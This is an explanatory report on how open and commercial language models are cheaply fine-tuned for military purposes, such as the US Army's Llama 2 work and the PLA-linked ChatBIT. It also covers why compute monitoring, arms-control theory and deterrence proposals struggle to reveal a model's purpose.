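# Turning commercial AI models to military use through cheap fine-tuning, and what compute monitoring can see of it

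## How a general model is made and later given a purpose

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that businesses could download and build into their own products. The US Army's Research and Analysis Center later trained one of these models further, for eight hours on eight chips, first on Army doctrine and then on general questions and answers, as Ruiz and Sell report in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024).

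Llama 2 is a general model, or foundation model, which means that its developer trained it on broad data and it can do many tasks, from summarising reports to writing computer code. Building a leading general model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Changing an existing model can cost very little, and the change, called a purpose shift, can give the model a military or other strategic purpose that its original training gave no sign of. Purpose shifts matter to governments that want to know what their rivals are doing with AI, because many monitoring proposals start from the first, expensive round of training, and a purpose shift happens afterwards.

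### From raw data to a finished product

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in the network's output. Once training ends, anyone who has the file of weights has the model. The file need not be large. Llama-2-7b, the version the Army used, has about seven billion weights, which take up 28 gigabytes at four bytes each.

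Pre-training comes first and gives a model its broad base of knowledge. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Much of the human work is preparing the data beforehand, which includes collecting it, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. The resulting model is good at continuing a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

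Post-training covers everything that a developer does to the weights after pre-training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of data, such as radiological images for medical use. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, as judged by people or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as moderately demanding of chips and highly demanding of labour, although machine-written training examples are reducing the labour. Since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Monitoring only pre-training therefore misses some of the growth in capability, as well as any change of purpose.

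A developer can deploy a model without changing its weights. The developer builds it into a system with a chat window, filters and perhaps web access, then lets people use it. Deployment still requires chips because every answer takes computation. The stages don't always happen in order, because developers often fine-tune a model again after release to keep it current without repeating pre-training.

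The stages differ more in order and scale than in training method. Ruiz and Sell call the first half of their run "continued pretraining", in which the model kept learning from raw text, but the text was now Army doctrine. The collection held about 80 million tokens, whereas training a model of that size from scratch takes trillions. Any finished model can be trained further, by its developer or by somebody else. The model that a round starts from is its base model, and the result is a derived model.

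### Three ways to change what a model is for

The Army team updated all of the model's weights. Full fine-tuning is the most demanding method because the chips must hold and update every weight, but the demands are modest for a small model. The team used simple scripts to gather more than 4,300 unclassified documents from an Army website. For a later version, it started from Mistral-7B, an open model by the French company Mistral, and used a larger open model to turn the doctrine into roughly 500,000 question-and-answer pairs. Training on these and about 300,000 general pairs took 26 hours on four chips, or nearly 72 hours including the time to write the pairs. The resulting model scored 69.9% on 577 questions from Army officers' courses, compared with 60.8% for Mistral's own instruction-following model of the same size. The two models also differ in their general instruction data, so the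 nine-point gap can't be attributed to the doctrine alone.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, dates from 2021 and avoids most of the work. It leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small set of added ones. A network stores its weights in matrices, that is, rectangular tables of numbers. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

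W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number that the developer chooses. Training then adjusts r × (d + k) numbers in place of d × k. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, that makes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. The saving has a price, since the added product can shift each matrix in at most r independent directions.

China Brief's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes LoRA as a crucial technique for customising Llama that lets Chinese researchers teach a model military terminology without retraining all of it. A later variant, QLoRA, also uses fewer bits to store each weight that training leaves unchanged. Ruiz and Sell write that QLoRA makes it possible to fine-tune models of 70 billion weights on consumer graphics cards with little loss in performance, and they think the hardware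 needs of fine-tuning could become negligible if the trend continues.

Scaffolding, the software around a model, requires no training. It consists of the instructions that go in with each request, a search function over a store of documents, the tools that the model can call, and the loop that feeds each result back in and prompts the model for the next step. The Army centre tried using a model without further training before it fine-tuned any. In October 2022, while supporting a large Army experiment, its analysts ran T0, an open model with three billion weights, on classified networks to summarise documents and sort them by topic and sentiment. T0 did well in many cases but less well on Army jargon and descriptions of equipment, so the team turned to fine-tuning.

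Better general models may have weakened the case for fine-tuning. In the same comparison that showed the gain over Mistral's model, a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights and no Army fine-tuning scored 72.9% on the officers' questions, three points above the Army's best model. It did much worse on another Army task, judging whether one sentence properly follows another (59% against 86%), so the specialised training still helped there. But where a general model already performs well in the field, its purpose can come entirely from the software and documents around it, leaving no later training to detect.

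### Who can adapt a model, and who can watch

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. Anyone with the chips can adapt it by any of these routes on their own machines, and the original developer cannot see them do it or recall the copies. Licence terms are a weak substitute for being able to see how a model is used. Meta's terms bar military applications, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported, yet researchers at institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army built ChatBIT, a model for military question-answering, on Llama. The Japan Times (2024) traces the discovery to the researchers' own academic paper. The Army's models are public knowledge for the same reason. The known cases are thus mostly ones that somebody chose to publish, so they give little indication of how many others exist.

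The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests.

A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Customers can put scaffolding around it, but they can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that service. The training data and every later request then go to the developer's servers, where the developer can see them, so an army that fine-tuned a hosted model would be exposing its material to a company.

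OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning to ordinary customers. Its *Deprecations* page records a notice sent to users on 7 May 2026, and a customer quotes the terms in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and nobody can after that. Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

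None of this binds the developer. A company with a closed model can adapt it for its own country's armed forces on its own premises, and a rival government would see neither the weights nor the data. With an open-weight model, the rival can at least download the base model and test what it can do. Closed weights protect against misuse by outsiders, but they also make it harder for other states to track a state's own use of the model.

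Distillation also weakens the distinction between open and hosted models. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so some of a hosted model's capabilities may pass into a model that somebody else controls. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

### Why the large training run became the thing to watch

The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100, a chip for AI work, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold one government set for mandatory reporting, would take ten thousand of these chips about a year. Newer chips are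 faster, but real runs fall short of the rated speed.

Machines in those numbers are hard to hide. Their chips have to be manufactured and delivered, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Each chip draws several hundred watts or more, so a hundred thousand of them need tens of megawatts before any cooling, as well as a large building and grid connection. Unlike data and algorithms, which can be shared as files, chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can withhold.

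The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme that builds on this. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check the notice before granting access. At first, the scheme would cover only large training runs.

Heim and Koessler go further and argue for counting only pre-training compute. The known statistical laws that link compute to performance are based on pre-training. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and added about 14% in the largest case they knew of in 2024, excluding a small robotics model. Other firms also fine-tune the same base model so often that recalculating the total each time would be impractical. These are sound reasons for the regulator they have in mind, who wants to find the most capable models. But the same facts make it harder for a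 government to learn what a rival's model is for. The fine-tuning that could reveal this is frequent, spread across many developers, and can be small enough to run on eight chips in eight hours, with no need for a new power line.

### The claim and its parts

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) states the concern most clearly. It argues that general models make it easier to turn civilian technology to military use, and so make it difficult for one state to discern another's intentions. Applied to training, the argument is that a country's companies can openly train a general model for commercial reasons and later give it a military purpose with little computing power. A rival who watches the large training runs then learns roughly what the country's models could do, but not what they will be used for.

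This combines three claims: the shift is cheap, it comes late, and it is hard to detect. Each can be true or false regardless of the others.

The Army's training run was cheap, but training is only part of what Hickey counts as the cost of conversion, which also includes research for specific military applications, testing in a military setting, and fitting the model to military hardware and existing defence systems. An assistant that answers questions about doctrine needs little of this additional work, but a model that helps to select targets would need a great deal. Converting that model could be expensive, and slow enough for others to notice, even if the fine-tuning took an afternoon.

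A developer could give a model a military purpose before fine-tuning, by mixing military documents into the pre-training data from the start. A rival can see the pre-training run but might not detect its purpose, because the chips draw power in much the same way whatever the text is about. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that one proposed set of instruments, tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips, could not verify what the computation is about.

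How hard an adaptation is to see depends on who is looking. If a cheap, late adaptation runs on a developer's own servers, the developer can see it fully but a foreign government can't see it at all. If it runs on rented chips, the cloud company has a record of who rented how many machines and for how long, but perhaps not of why.

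## The theoretical argument: why capability does not reveal purpose

Reactors, rockets and satellites have both civilian and military uses, and governments have spent decades trying to agree on limits to the military ones. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe asked why governments succeeded with some of these dual-use technologies and failed with others. The argument that general models conceal a state's intentions applies their theory to AI, so it shares the theory's gaps as well as its supporting evidence.

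### Two properties of a dual-use technology

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes. The simplest is physical characteristics, such as the heavy guns and armour that a warship has and a cargo ship lacks. The development pathway matters because some weapons share equipment and production methods with civilian goods, while others need their own. Deployment helps outsiders tell the uses apart when armed forces station and operate the technology differently from the way companies do. Speed of conversion matters because others have more time to notice a slow one.

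Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more inspectors might accidentally learn about things they did not come to check. Inspectors confirming that a commercial factory was not secretly building armed drones would also see the company's trade secrets and how the country could produce its other military drones. By contrast, an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft.

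A treaty needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but governments will reject inspection that reveals too much else. Low distinguishability means more inspection is needed, and high integration makes that inspection more harmful. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination the dead zone, where they expect almost any agreement to fail.

To test this, they listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era and checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They rated each technology high or low on both properties and split its history wherever a rating changed, which produced 29 episodes. Then they read treaties, negotiating records and declassified intelligence reports to learn what had blocked or shaped agreement.

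| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970. Agreements with various kinds of verification. | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. |
| **High integration** | 16 episodes, including aircraft, ships and artillery. Mostly agreements that rely on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. One agreement, on biological weapons, without verification. |

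The researchers rated 23 of the 29 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. They also drew up the categories and judged the outcomes, so the result is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide. The dead zone contains only five episodes, and for motor vehicles the researchers list no treaty that states even considered.

### Satellites, rockets and reactors

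The case histories are stronger evidence than the count. In the 1960s American officials were confident that they could tell an armed Soviet satellite from a harmless one, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 left verification to each side's own intelligence services. During the 1970s spacecraft became better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Over the same period, armed forces and companies came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans, who regarded it as civilian, struggled to find a way to prove that it was. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose enough information to create "an unacceptable risk".

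Worsening relations between the superpowers are another possible explanation, but the first talks stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The two governments had also signed a treaty in June 1979 on long-range missiles, which were easy to distinguish from civilian rockets.

Soviet missiles and space rockets were not always easy to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but the space programme and the missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States asked for inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks ended. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and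 the two sides agreed on limits. Some scholars credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the change to the rockets and their facilities. If they are right, military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart when they develop in different directions.

Nuclear power is the closest parallel to a purpose shift. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and a CIA report in 1957 noted that a country with a large civilian programme would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons programme. As with AI models, the expensive general capability comes first and the military step after it is cheaper. States still accepted intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to low integration, meaning that nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy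 and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have no such advantage. They predict that military AI will look like civilian AI, and that states will refuse to open their algorithms to inspection because so many other systems depend on them. But AI is not one of the 24 technologies they study. They exclude anything that only enables or improves weapons, which covers much of what general models do for armed forces. The appendix to *Dual Use Deception* rates two of AI's ingredients, semiconductors and high-performance computers, as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put both in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe do not count such cases as support, because states had little to gain from limiting these technologies. The dead zone therefore gives a reason to expect trouble with AI treaties, but it does not provide a record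 of past attempts to control a comparable technology.

### The same test at each stage of a general model

Hickey, whose paper lists his affiliation as OpenAI, applies the existing idea of distinguishability separately to four parts of a model's development, which often overlap in practice. He rates each part using his own judgement rather than measurements.

| Stage | Component | How easily an outsider can tell military from civilian |
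|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| | Algorithms | Very low |
| | Computing power | Low to medium |
| Capabilities | Generality | Falls as models become more general |
| | Knowledge of particular fields | Falls as models improve in key fields |
| | Uncertainty about capabilities | Falls as uncertainty grows |
| System use cases | Hardware | High |
| | Software | Medium |
| | Information environment | Medium |
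| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises as military and civilian versions diverge |
| | Spillover | Falls as civilian advances carry over to military use |

Computing power is the easiest input to monitor because large amounts of it leave physical traces. A watcher has to find the chips, establish that they are working on a general model, tell training from everyday use, and then decide whether the purpose is civilian or military. Power consumption, cooling water and heat help with the earlier steps but not with the last. Data reveals more about purpose, if anyone can see it, and some of the best evidence comes from fine-tuning, the last and smallest part of training. Hickey points out that fine-tuning data discloses more about a developer than pre-training data does, because it is smaller and more specific. A general object-recognition model could serve almost anyone, but one fine-tuned on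 satellite and sensor data to detect the movements of a rival's missiles has a fairly obvious purpose.

A model's capabilities reveal less about its purpose as the model becomes more general. Planning far ahead is as useful to a company as to an army. Hickey contrasts general models with Aegis, an American missile defence system whose narrow software can deal with short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly at most other tasks. Deploying Aegis can signal a limited aim because of those limits. A general model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile might also predict that of a longer-range one, so it gives other states less reassurance. Aegis would still need different hardware to attack distant targets, which is why Hickey rates hardware as the easiest component to distinguish.

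Aircraft show how much telling military technology from civilian depends on hardware. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian fixed-wing aircraft as easy to distinguish from 1903 to 2020, even though the Boeing 737 airliner shares its basic airframe with the P-8 Poseidon, which hunts submarines. They do so because combat aircraft have no civilian equivalent and the military versions of airliners are heavily modified. In the 1930s, when the two industries shared many innovations, airlines wanted comfort, safety and efficiency while air forces wanted speed and manoeuvrability. A military AI model derived from a commercial one is also a modified civilian product, but the modifications are different numbers in a file, or different documents and tools around the model. Hickey doubts that even inspectors standing next to a weapon could confirm which model it was running, since its owner can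 change the software so easily.

Military and civilian models might still diverge, as rockets did. A drone has little room for computing equipment and can't wait for a response from a distant data centre, so it needs a different model from the one used in an office assistant. Those limits matter less in military planning and weapons development, and Hickey leaves open whether the models will diverge there. He expects them to be similar in scientific, engineering and military research.

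Cheap fine-tuning lowers the convertibility cost, which is the money, time and effort needed to turn a civilian capability into a military one. It does so because pre-training has already supplied abilities with both civilian and military uses. A high convertibility cost protects outsiders, because a slow and expensive conversion leaves more evidence and gives them more time to notice it. Hickey concludes that low convertibility costs also hurt honest states. A government with purely civilian aims can't easily prove it, because its rivals know how quickly those aims could change. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own benefit alarm another and provoke it to respond.

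Fine-tuning is only one part of converting a model to military use, though. Hickey asks how much military capability improves when civilian models improve by a given amount. If the two improvements are nearly equal, outsiders will struggle to tell them apart. In July 2024 he judged that the military gain was still small, because models were too unreliable for many military settings and armed forces would have to test them and retrain their staff. The dilemma he described was therefore partly a prediction about what would happen as those barriers fell.

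Hickey's employer is a reason for caution mainly about his remedies. He considers limits on weapon platforms more workable than limits on models, an approach that would leave companies such as OpenAI free to train and sell general models. He also credits developers' usage rules with discouraging military use, though he notes that they do not constrain open-weight models. His diagnosis is less suspect because it points to a danger in his employer's own products and builds on outside research.

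### What a large training run tells a rival

An invented example shows why watching training runs says so little about purpose. Suppose a government believes there is a 20% chance that a rival's AI programme has a strategic purpose and an 80% chance that it is purely commercial. A strategic programme would be 95% likely to carry out a large training run. A commercial one would be 90% likely to, because customers pay for better models. The government then detects a large run. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

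P(strategic | run) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 0.21

The government's suspicion rises from 20% to about 21%, because the run is almost as likely under one explanation as under the other. Better satellites would not help, since the example already assumes that the government has seen the run with certainty. Even if every further run counted as independent evidence, the government would have to see 26 of them before a strategic purpose became more likely than not.

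The government would learn more from seeing no run. A strategic programme has a 5% chance of skipping the run and a commercial one has a 10% chance, so the government's estimate of the probability that the programme is strategic would fall to 11%.

The result depends heavily on the 90%. In a country with hardly any market for AI, a commercial programme might have only a 10% chance of carrying out a large run, and the same observation would raise the suspicion from 20% to 70%. The argument is therefore strongest for countries with large AI industries.

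Evidence that emerges after pre-training can strongly indicate a model's purpose. Suppose the government later learns that the rival has fine-tuned the model on pictures of missile launchers, which is 40% likely if the purpose is strategic and 1% likely if it is commercial. The government's estimate of the probability that the purpose is strategic then rises from 21% to 91%. If it stops monitoring when pre-training ends, it will miss this evidence.

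### Hidden purposes and purposes nobody has chosen

The example assumes that the rival already has a purpose and hides it. A hidden purpose leaves evidence in budgets, orders and the memories of staff, which spies, defectors or inspectors might uncover. After the First World War, Allied inspectors faced some 7,000 factories in Germany, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. Vaynman and Volpe recount in their appendix that one firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under the guise of railway development. The inspectors made repeated surprise visits to check that factories had not gone back to making arms. Germany had to accept these visits because it had lost the war, but the countries that now lead in AI are seldom in that position.

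A purpose that nobody has chosen yet leaves no such evidence. A spy with full access to Meta in 2023 could have learned all of the company's plans for Llama 2 without learning that others would build American and Chinese military models on Llama, because Meta did not know this either. The developer and the eventual military user can be different organisations, even in different countries.

Suppose a government is certain that a rival's programme is commercial today, but sees a 20% chance that the rival will later choose a strategic use. If that choice is unrelated to the reasons for the training run, the run is equally likely either way, so observing it leaves the estimate at 20%. Even perfect knowledge of the rival's intent during training would not predict the later use. The run does show how much the rival could do if it made that choice.

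Japan has the means to produce nuclear weapons but is not pursuing them, and Hickey notes that this gives it leverage in security talks. A government could likewise support a commercial AI industry partly to keep a military option open, without having decided to use it. A spy might find evidence that the government wants this option, but not of when or how it would use it.

A thorough inspection at the right moment could expose a hidden purpose, but to catch a purpose that had not yet been chosen, inspectors would have to keep watching for as long as anyone had a copy of the weights. This may be one reason to favour the alternative Vaynman and Volpe suggest for AI, which is to regulate what states do with a technology rather than its development. They acknowledge the drawback that others can respond only after the damage is done.

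### Whether purpose matters for deterrence

A rival's purpose matters less if its capability alone is enough to provoke a response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe such a response to superintelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system could dominate the others if it kept control of it, and would endanger them all if it lost control. They therefore expect each major power to sabotage any rival project that comes close, and the threat of sabotage to deter them all. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threatened measures begin with espionage and escalate through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They argue that the leading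 AI powers are already in this position.

The argument then depends on the red line, the act that triggers the response. If the line is a capability, such as expert-level virology or highly sophisticated cyberattack, a company that trains a model with that capability for hospitals or software firms crosses it just as a military laboratory would. A large training run is also much better evidence of what a model can do than of what it is for. With this kind of red line, the difficulty of reading intentions matters much less.

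Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to spare data centres that only run consumer services, and they propose inspections to separate destabilising projects from acceptable use. But the same general model, on the same chips, could serve both consumers and a destabilising project, so inspectors would still have to determine its purpose.

A red line can also prohibit a way of using AI. On the social network X, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he calls the most credible path to superintelligence. He argues that this would probably take months, so rivals could notice and disrupt it. Such a project would start with existing models, and the training run that produced them might have looked like any other. His argument is plausible for a project that uses a great many chips for months, but it is less reassuring for smaller projects, such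 as adapting a model to plan military operations.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which quotes Hendrycks's example, is the most systematic critique. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. The essay sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
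2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the possible gain.
7. The state under threat responds to costs and benefits.

Purpose shifts make the first two conditions hard to meet. If the line is the size of a training run, a state can take the unwanted action later with a model it already has. If the line is a use, the state must cross it, but its rivals may be unable to see that happen. A capability line has problems too, because the result depends on when the capability is measured. MIRI points out that later training and scaffolding can extend what a model can do in ways its developers can't entirely foresee. A model could pass a test at the end of pre-training and exceed the limit months later.

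MIRI also worries about how short the step is from acceptable to unacceptable use, for example from letting AI systems write software on their own to having a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. A state could also approach the line gradually, so that no single advance seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it can detect only through those inspections.

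MIRI argues that sabotage would mostly cause delay, since developers can return to a saved version of a model and resume training. Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Sabotage is even less effective against a purpose shift, because an attack on the training run comes too late once the weights exist, and adapting the model later may need only a few chips.

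*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that rivals would struggle even to measure each other's progress. Chips, computing power and data centres are visible, but they are incomplete signs of progress because better algorithms can also produce a leap. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. The commentary adds that progress may come in bursts and be spread over many laboratories, and that the spying needed to follow it could also be used for theft.

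The commentary also describes a possible false alarm in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. As in the Bayes example, the observation is correct but the inferred purpose is wrong. A government that feared permanent domination might feel compelled to act on a suspicion of only 21%, even though it would be wrong nearly four times in five.

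Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied, which would ease the conflict between transparency and secrecy. They call the idea speculative, and AI Frontiers argues that deterrence should not rely on tools that don't exist yet.

MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, for example at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor such a line more easily and would not need to know what the chips were for, because the limit would apply to commercial and military projects alike. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The limit would not affect models that already exist.

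## What the later training costs compared with the first

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text in a training run can estimate the computing required with simple arithmetic, and so test much of the claim that repurposing a model takes little computing. Adapting a small model to answer military questions takes a few hours on one chip, but one company says it has used several times as much computing to specialise a model as the original developer used to build it.

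### Estimating the work in a training run

The standard estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses this formula to measure different stages of training on the same scale. The six is roughly the number of operations the chips perform per weight for each token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards takes about four more, two to trace the error back through the network and two to calculate how much each weight should change.

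Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and only those weights count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tested similar formulas on this model and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million.

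The formula overstates the arithmetic in LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The chips no longer calculate a change for each original weight, but they still run every token through the whole network and trace the errors back. This takes about four operations per weight instead of six, a reduction of only about a third. LoRA reduces memory use by more, so it can run on fewer or cheaper chips.

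With reinforcement learning, the formula can greatly underestimate the compute used, because the model also has to write the text it learns from. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the work into generating attempts, judging them and updating the weights. Suppose a model writes four attempts at a problem, another model of the same size judges them all, and the developer trains on the best one. Writing and judging each take about two operations per weight per token, so the four attempts take 16, and the update adds six. The total is about 22 operations per weight for each token the model learns from, nearly four times the standard figure.

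Chips also work less efficiently when they generate text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15–35% of their rated speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. Their appendix puts the reinforcement learning range at 1–10%. Two runs with the same number of operations can therefore take very different amounts of chip time.

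### The cost of a military chatbot

ChatBIT, a military question-answering model built by researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), provides real numbers for the formula. The researchers trained Llama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. If the dialogues averaged 500 tokens, they came to 50 million tokens, compared with the two trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 2.

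Pre-training: 6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Fine-tuning: 6 × 13 billion × 50 million ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The pre-training takes 40,000 times as much computing as the fine-tuning. The number of weights is the same in both cases, so the ratio depends only on the amount of text. At 40% of its rated speed, one H100, an NVIDIA AI chip, would take under three hours to do the fine-tuning and more than twelve years to do the pre-training. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for renting a similar chip, the fine-tuning would cost between $4 and $8.

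Press accounts disagree on which version of Llama the researchers used. Meta trained the first Llama with 13 billion weights on one trillion tokens, so the ratio would halve to 20,000 if they used that model. The length of the dialogues is a guess, but even if they were ten times as long and the researchers trained on them three times, pre-training would still take more than 1,300 times as much compute, and the fine-tuning would take one chip about three and a half days.

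Real fine-tuning runs can take longer than the formula implies. The US Army's fine-tuning of Llama 2 used 64 chip-hours for a model about half this size, partly because it included a second round of training on general questions. At those rates, 64 chip-hours still cost less than $200.

### Sixteen chips for a month

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory published a request for sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. McFaul and Bresnick found the request among Chinese military procurement documents and describe it in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. It gives a realistic size for a small military project, though it does not prove that the laboratory got the chips or planned to train the models rather than just run them.

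Denain and Wu give a rated speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. This figure is for the 16-bit numbers common in training. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so at 40% of the rated speed sixteen chips could perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

The 40% may be too high. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the H800, which would put the total between 0.6 and 1.4 × 10²². But switching to 8-bit numbers would roughly double the rated speed.

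The project would still fall far below the compute thresholds that regulators have chosen. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, about 600 times the project's compute, and a former US reporting rule used 10²⁶, about 6,000 times the project's compute. The sixteen chips would need 50 years to reach the EU threshold.

Yet the chips could do a great deal of fine-tuning. In a month they could train Qwen-32B on about 85 billion tokens, a thousand times the size of the US Army's collection of doctrine. The laboratory would probably run out of suitable military text long before computing time. In nine or ten months, the same chips could repeat all of the pre-training of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

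### How large post-training has become

The leading developers now use far more computing for post-training than was used in either of these examples. Heim and Koessler's figure for fine-tuning, about 1% of pre-training compute, was typical in 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) similarly put fine-tuning at typically below 1% of pre-training compute, and sometimes below 0.01%.

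The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, so post-training took about 0.2% as much chip time as pre-training. A year later, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. The company argued that open models were weak on hard tasks partly because their developers had used too little computing power at this stage.

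The 0.2% figure was already somewhat misleading, because DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason partly from the company's R1 models, and 5,000 hours are far too few to have included R1's training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, one of those models, used one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

Epoch AI estimates that pre-training took 90–99% of all training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Developers then found that they could greatly improve models through reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training grew fourfold to fivefold a year. Epoch AI thought reasoning training could soon make up most of all training compute.

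Part of the change comes from smaller pre-training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With newer methods, the same spending on post-training could give similar performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Post-training's share of the total cost rises from 1% to 9%, although the developer spends no more on it. Epoch AI also expected the rapid growth in post-training to end within about a year, because once post-training is a large part of the total cost, tripling it nearly triples the total.

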